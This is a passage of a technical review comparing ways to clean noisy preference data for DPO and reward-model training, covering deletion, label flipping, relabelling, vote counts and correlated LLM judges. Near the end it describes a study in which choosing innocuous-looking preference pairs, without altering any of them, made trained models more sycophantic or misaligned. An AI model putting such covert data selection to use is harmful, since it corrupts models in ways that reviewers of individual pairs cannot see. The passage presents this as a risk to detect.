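Results on the original labels matter most to a developer, and they conflict. Wang, Liu and colleagues found large gains, with UDPO beating ordinary DPO by 14 points on TL;DR before they flipped any labels. Xu and colleagues found no gain in win rate on UltraFeedback (66.9% for their method, 67.0% for ordinary DPO), although accuracy on test pairs rose from 68.2% to 73.1%.

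The large gain on TL;DR probably has little to do with wrong labels. Inserting 20% flips lowered ordinary DPO's result by only 7.6 points, so the original errors would have to do about twice as much damage to account for a 14-point gain. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap in every pair and makes no allowance for flips, did just as well as UDPO on the original labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, which gives ordinary DPO ample time to widen gaps too far. Any loss that limits the gaps could then help, even if every label were right.

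Their settings support the same conclusion. They tried three values of a at each noise level and reported the best, and even the lowest value corresponds to an assumed flip rate of 29%. The rescaled version of UDPO did best on HH-RLHF with larger values, even when they inserted no flips. Yet an ordinary DPO model's 72% accuracy on that dataset rules out a random flip rate near 44%.

Other work suggests that restraint explains part of the benefit. Luo and colleagues report that RW-DPO trained with 10% to 30% of labels flipped had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels. Undoing the flips could not by itself have produced that result. Duan and colleagues built a reward model that relies on few features and does not estimate the flip rate. Without inserted flips, its accuracy on held-out pairs was 74.2%, compared with 68.8% for the ordinary model, and it also held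 up better with 40% of labels flipped.

Some methods that correct for wrong labels lower performance when the labels are already good. Xu and colleagues tested several methods, without flipping any labels, on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen responses are much better than the rejected ones. Ordinary DPO had a win rate of 87.0%, compared with 77.3% for robust DPO and 70.5% for ROPO. Conservative DPO did slightly better than ordinary DPO, at 88.4%.

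*Provably Robust DPO* reports that robust DPO clearly beat ordinary and conservative DPO with Llama 2 7B, but does not establish how robust DPO compares with flipping some of the suspect labels.

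## Is it better to delete, flip or redo suspect labels?

Deleting suspect pairs usually produces a better model than flipping their labels, unless people helped identify the wrong labels. Relabelling can beat both, but it costs more, and extra votes help little when the voters make the same mistakes.

### Thirteen cleaning methods

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) used their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, to compare 13 ways of cleaning HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses in each cleaned dataset and then applied DPO. They scored the trained models' answers to test prompts with a reward model that was not used for cleaning.

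Ten of the methods combine one of five tests for suspect pairs with either deletion or flipping. A pair is suspect if:

- GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher.
- Its reward gap, averaged over eight models trained on the same dataset, is among the smallest.
- All six of a group of public reward models score the rejected response higher.
- At least four of the six do.
- Its difficulty gap is among the smallest. Difficulty measures how poorly a language model predicts a response given the prompt, relative to how poorly it does so without the prompt. The gap is the chosen response's difficulty minus the rejected one's.

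The other three methods only delete. One uses the difficulty of the chosen response. The other two ignore the labels and use a model that tags each prompt by topic and task. They keep 6,000 prompts, either the ones with the most tags (complexity) or the ones that add new tags (diversity). These are the average rewards:

| Test for suspect pairs | Remedy | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
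|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | Delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap | Delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models | Delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Most of the six | Delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
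| | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Difficulty gap | Delete | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| | Flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |
| Difficulty of chosen response | Delete | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Prompt complexity | Delete | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompt diversity | Delete | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Deletion beat flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It also beat leaving the data uncleaned in 13 of the 20, while flipping did so in only three. The only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets was deleting the pairs whose labels conflicted with the scores of most of the six reward models.

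Several judges may have done better than GPT-4o alone because a vote cancels some of the mistakes that each model makes on its own. This is likelier than Yeh and Li's explanation, which is about pairs in which both responses are harmful. They argue that a single judge, which has to pick one response, will match the label about half the time and so keep the pair, while six models tend to split, so that more of these pairs get deleted. But deletion requires four votes against the label, and six models choosing at random would reach four only 34% of the time, so they would delete fewer of these pairs than a single judge would.

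### Why flipping did worse

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pairs has 2,500 wrong labels. A filter flags 2,500 pairs, and 1,500 of those (60%) really are mislabelled. If errors are random, N labels with an error rate of ε are worth about N(1 − 2ε)² correct ones to a reward model, which makes it possible to compare the remedies:

| Treatment of the flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Worth in correct labels |
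|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 10,000 | 2,500 (25%) | 2,500 |
| Flip them | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 3,600 |
| Delete them | 7,500 | 1,000 (13%) | 4,030 |
| Relabel them, with 90% accuracy | 10,000 | 1,250 (12.5%) | 5,630 |

Flipping corrects 1,500 labels but makes 1,000 correct ones wrong. If the number of errors in the rest of the data stays at 1,000, flipping is better than deletion only when more than about 67% of the flagged labels are wrong. Below about 33%, leaving the flagged pairs unchanged is best.

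This calculation assumes that every pair has a better response, but many flagged pairs don't have one. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product information. The responses were usually generic or invented, so flipping the label could not make the pair useful. Some of the flagged labels were also correct.

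Flipping a label also changes which response the model imitates before DPO. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the judge used by Kumar and colleagues rated both responses unsafe in 82% of pairs, so a flip mostly replaces one unsafe example with another, while deletion removes both. This may partly explain why deleting the pairs whose labels conflicted with most of the reward models raised the average reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while flipping those labels lowered it to 3.18.

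Another result on PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't fit this explanation. Deleting only the pairs that all six models disputed lowered the reward to 3.27, even though no labels were flipped. Deleting those same pairs along with others led to 8.48. Two other reward models gave similarly poor scores to the 3.27 run, so the answers probably did get worse. Small changes in this dataset may determine whether a model trained on it mostly refuses or mostly complies. Repeated runs could test this, but Yeh and Li give one result per setting. The fall to 3.18 is therefore a poor measure of the harm that flipping does.

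### Choosing prompts without checking the labels

Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts, chosen without regard to the labels, raised the average reward on HH-RLHF from 6.00 to 6.72, even though it discarded about 96% of the data. This may still have removed many bad labels, because annotators have almost nothing to check when they compare two replies to "hello", but several things to check when the prompt asks for a three-day vegetarian menu on a fixed budget.

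The model also trained for much less time. With 64 pairs per update, DPO takes about 94 updates on 6,000 pairs and about 2,500 on the full HH-RLHF training set. Many of the chosen responses in that dataset are poor, so a model that imitates fewer of them may keep more of what it learned in pretraining. PrefCleanBench did not include a control trained on 6,000 randomly selected pairs, which would have shown how much of the gain came from shorter training.

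Selecting by complexity was less reliable with other models. Yeh and Li repeated the experiment with four more base models, which gave 16 combinations of model and dataset. Selecting by complexity lowered the reward in nine of them. Deletion by majority vote lowered it in five, all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, deletion by majority vote helped every model they tried.

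### Cleaning and noise-robust losses

Yeh and Li also trained Llama 3 8B with seven other losses. One was robust DPO, which corrects for an assumed flip rate:

| Loss | Data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Original | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| | Majority-disputed pairs deleted | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Robust DPO | Original | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
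| | Majority-disputed pairs deleted | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

On all four datasets, robust DPO trained on the cleaned data did worse than ordinary DPO trained on the original data. That doesn't show the robust loss is worse, because the scores also depend on how well each loss was tuned. Yeh and Li list a single learning rate and a single β for preference training. Robust DPO has a larger gradient on every pair than ordinary DPO does, so settings that suit one may not suit the other.

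Comparisons within one loss are fairer. Deletion improved robust DPO on every dataset, so cleaning was still useful with a robust loss. Deletion by majority vote raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of eight losses and four datasets. Yeh and Li suggest that robust DPO benefits more from choosing complex prompts than from deleting disputed labels, but each method gave the higher average reward on two of the four datasets.

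### How far to trust the scores

The datasets have no verified labels, so PrefCleanBench can't show how many of the deleted labels were wrong. It measures only what the trained model writes. The two tests based on gaps also had an advantage, because Yeh and Li tried deleting or flipping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result.

Besides average reward, the evaluation used GPT-4o to compare each trained model with the one trained on the original data, across 200 prompts. Wins and ties both counted as successes, so an equally good model can score well above 50%. If 30% of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, it scores 65%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored between 58% and 69%, though ten of them lowered the average reward. With 200 prompts, each score also has a margin of error of six or seven points. People and GPT-4o agreed closely in a check of 50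 comparisons, but all 50 came from one method on HH-RLHF.

The average reward has a different weakness. Six reward models voted on which pairs to delete, and another reward model scored the result. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that most of the top reward models of the time shared base models or training data with one earlier series. Its examples include the families of the scorer and of most of the six voters. If these models all give higher rewards to a certain style, deleting pairs whose labels go against that style will raise the score even if people would see no improvement.

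Small differences may also be chance. Yeh and colleagues trained the same base model on the original HH-RLHF data in two studies with nearly the same settings, and the same reward model scored the result 5.30 in the earlier study and 6.00 in PrefCleanBench. In the earlier study, flipping the pairs where most of eight reward models scored the rejected response higher gave 7.40, and deleting them gave 7.14. In PrefCleanBench, flipping gave 7.01 and deletion gave 7.29. Both gaps are much smaller than the 0.70 between the two scores for uncleaned data. Either remedy probably helps on HH-RLHF, but it is unclear which is better there.

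The earlier study also tested a mixed remedy. It flipped labels that all eight models disagreed with, because many of those were plain mistakes. It deleted harmlessness pairs where five to seven models disagreed with the label, because both responses were often bad, and kept the rest. The average reward was 7.32, no better than flipping every pair where most models disagreed with the label, but the mixed remedy preserves more of the annotators' honest disagreements.

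### Relabelling with people

NVIDIA's HelpSteer projects are the largest recent releases of human preference data, according to Lambert. In the second project, annotators compared responses that had previously only been graded separately. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues added an option that most older datasets lack, "neither response is valid". They removed a pair if even one annotator chose it. Annotators had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, and they could search the web but not use language models. Reward models trained on this dataset reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, about ten points above the best earlier result that the team cites.

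Collecting preference data is expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks. Buyers usually throw out more of the early batches than of later ones, while they and the vendor work out the instructions.

### Relabelling with people and models

Liu and colleagues used a small number of human labels to check a very large dataset. They gathered about 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage repeated these steps eight times:

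1. People labelled a "gold" set. A language model had drafted criteria for each pair, and annotators could use search engines and language models, but they had to make the final decision themselves.
2. The team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, then tested it on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data.
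4. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage needed no more human labels. A pair stayed in the dataset if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on the gold labels, and with either the LLM judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all. Models therefore checked nearly all of the 26 million pairs.

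An experiment on the first round shows that rechecking a pair does little unless the checker knows what to look for and can check facts. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. Data checked by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when the checkers also had the drafted criteria, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and language models as well. In a separate test, relabelling by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

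Language models alone matched the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar gold examples, they matched 93% and 84%. People working without language models matched 81% and 76%. The comparison is biased towards the combined method because people using language models produced the gold labels. The figures therefore measure how well each method reproduces the team's procedure, not how often it is right.

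#### When flipping works

Liu and colleagues also had people check samples of the pairs that different reward models would keep or flip:

| Reward models making the decision | People agreed with keeping | People agreed with flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained only on gold labels | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold-label model together | 86% | 92% |

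With the two ordinary models, people supported 60% of the flips. That is about the same rate as in the example of 10,000 pairs, where deletion was better. At 92% support, flipping is clearly better than deletion. The reward models in PrefCleanBench had no such human guidance, which may explain why their flips did so badly.

The team's training results support the same conclusion. With human guidance, a reward model trained on the filtered data scored 79.0 by the eighth round, and adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised this to 83.0. Without human guidance, the score was 74.2 before adding the reversed pairs and 74.5 after. Across the starting data and all eight rounds, flipping added 2.0 to 5.2 points with human guidance, while its effect without guidance ranged from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 0.3.

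Some of the improvement on benchmarks may not be real, because Land and Bikel found that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model matches benchmark labels that look wrong unusually often. But the model also gave better results in reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after training with it, compared with 34.4 after training with an older and much larger reward model.

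*PLC-DPO*, a training method, assigns each label a probability of being reversed instead of choosing whether to keep or flip it. In a test where 20% of the labels were deliberately flipped, it gave the flipped pairs an average probability of 47% and the unaltered pairs 20%. The unaltered pairs still received about 62% of the total probability because there were four times as many of them. A rule that flipped every label with a probability above 50% would have missed many of the inserted errors, so partial corrections make sense here.

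### Is a second vote worth its price?

If annotators err independently on 25% of pairs, going from one vote to three removes 9.4 percentage points of error, and going from three to five removes only 5.2. Someone with money for 30,000 labels could spend it in these ways:

| Votes per pair | Pairs | Labels still wrong | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 25% | 7,500 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 15.6% | 4,730 |
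| 5 | 6,000 | 10.4% | 3,770 |

For training, labelling more pairs once each is better than collecting three votes per pair, as long as new pairs cost almost nothing. Three votes are better value if preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as labelling it. Expert-written prompts can easily cost that much, but prompts from a public chat log with model-generated responses usually don't.

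Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a similar conclusion for image labels. They proved that a fixed budget is better spent on one label per example when annotators are accurate enough. Their method estimates each annotator's accuracy from these single labels by checking how often that person agrees with a model trained on everyone's labels. If some annotators are careful and others click at random, the careful ones will agree with the model more often. But an annotator who rejects a bias that most others share will also disagree with the model, and so look unreliable.

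Getting several votes on each label, or having an expert check it, is more useful for test data than for training data. Adding more questions to a benchmark makes its scores more precise, but it doesn't remove the effect of wrong labels.

A pair needs a third vote only if the first two annotators disagree, because otherwise the third cannot change the majority. Skipping the unnecessary votes gives the same labels with an average of 2.375 votes per pair instead of three. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a more elaborate rule for skipping votes, which cut the cost of labelling two image datasets by 35% and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels.

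Choosing which labels to recheck also helps. In the example of 10,000 pairs, relabelling the 2,500 flagged ones with 90% accuracy lowers the error rate from 25% to 12.5%. Relabelling 2,500 random pairs would lower it only to about 21%. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) likewise found that targeted checks work better than random ones, and *ActiveLab* (2023) found that relabelling helps more as annotators become noisier. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* treats asking one expert repeatedly as equivalent to asking several people, which is reasonable when errors are slips but not when the expert has misread the guidelines.

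#### Votes from language models

Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o could judge all of HH-RLHF for about $350. Liu and colleagues' human labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 each, so having people relabel the whole training set once would cost between $16,000 and $113,000. Even the upper figure may be too low, because some of the annotators were unpaid members of the research team.

Cheap votes are a bargain only if they add information. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

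k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so the nine language models were worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If nine independent judges each erred 25% of the time, they would all be wrong on about four items in a million.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less correlation among ten judges of preference pairs, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Mixing model families and prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. A unanimous vote of all ten is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent votes would be. People also share errors, like the crowdworkers who liked invented web links, so the 15.6% and 10.4% figures are optimistic for human votes too.

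### What each remedy can damage

Deleting suspect pairs can leave even fewer examples of subjects that the dataset already covers poorly. Suppose 1% of pairs concern the customs of a small community, and half of their labels conflict with reward model scores, compared with a quarter of labels elsewhere. Deleting the conflicting pairs reduces the subject's share to 0.67%. The remaining pairs are also those whose labels agree with the scores, so the trained model may never learn what the community's own members preferred. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints in this way.

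Flipping can harm minority views more than deleting does, because it turns each dissenting label into another vote for the majority. Checking a random sample of proposed flips by hand would show whether enough of them are right, and would cost very little compared with training a model. The check should follow the labelling guidelines for the intended use, because annotators may have honestly answered a different question, as many LMArena users did when they voted against refusals.

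Relabelling replaces the original annotators' biases with those of whoever relabels the data. If a single LLM judge does it, its mistakes will no longer show up as disagreement between labels. Written criteria have a similar effect on human annotators. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may leave out minority preferences, and they discarded pairs when the annotator could not tell which response was better.

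A dataset can also be harmful even if every pair in it passes inspection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small model to select 25,000 ordinary preference pairs from about 740,000, without changing any of them. DPO on the selected pairs made models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on a random subset, depending on the selection method. Any cleaning method is also a selection, so it could shift a model's behaviour in ways that can't be seen in any single pair. Comparing a model trained on the cleaned data with one trained on a random subset of the same size would help detect this.

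Cleaning may also achieve little. Song and colleagues' corrections to HH-RLHF raised test accuracy by only a fraction of a point. The best remedy depends on why the label is suspect:

| Kind of error | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips in training data | Collect more pairs, or use a noise-robust loss | A wrong guess at the flip rate |
| Labels that people confirm are reversed | Flip them | Reversing honest minority choices |
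| Two bad responses, or a prompt with no useful answer | Delete the pair, or write a better response | Losing coverage of difficult subjects |
| Nearly equal responses | Record a tie or the split between annotators | Treating careless votes as real disagreement |
| A bias that most annotators share | Relabel with clearer guidelines and a way to check facts | Replacing one shared bias with another |
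| Differences in taste or values | Keep each annotator's label | Leaving the developer's choice between values unstated |
| A comparison used as a safety label | Label each response separately | Copying the judge's threshold for "unsafe" |
| Wrong answers in a benchmark | Have experts recheck every item, or a random sample if that costs too much | Checking only the items that one model failed |
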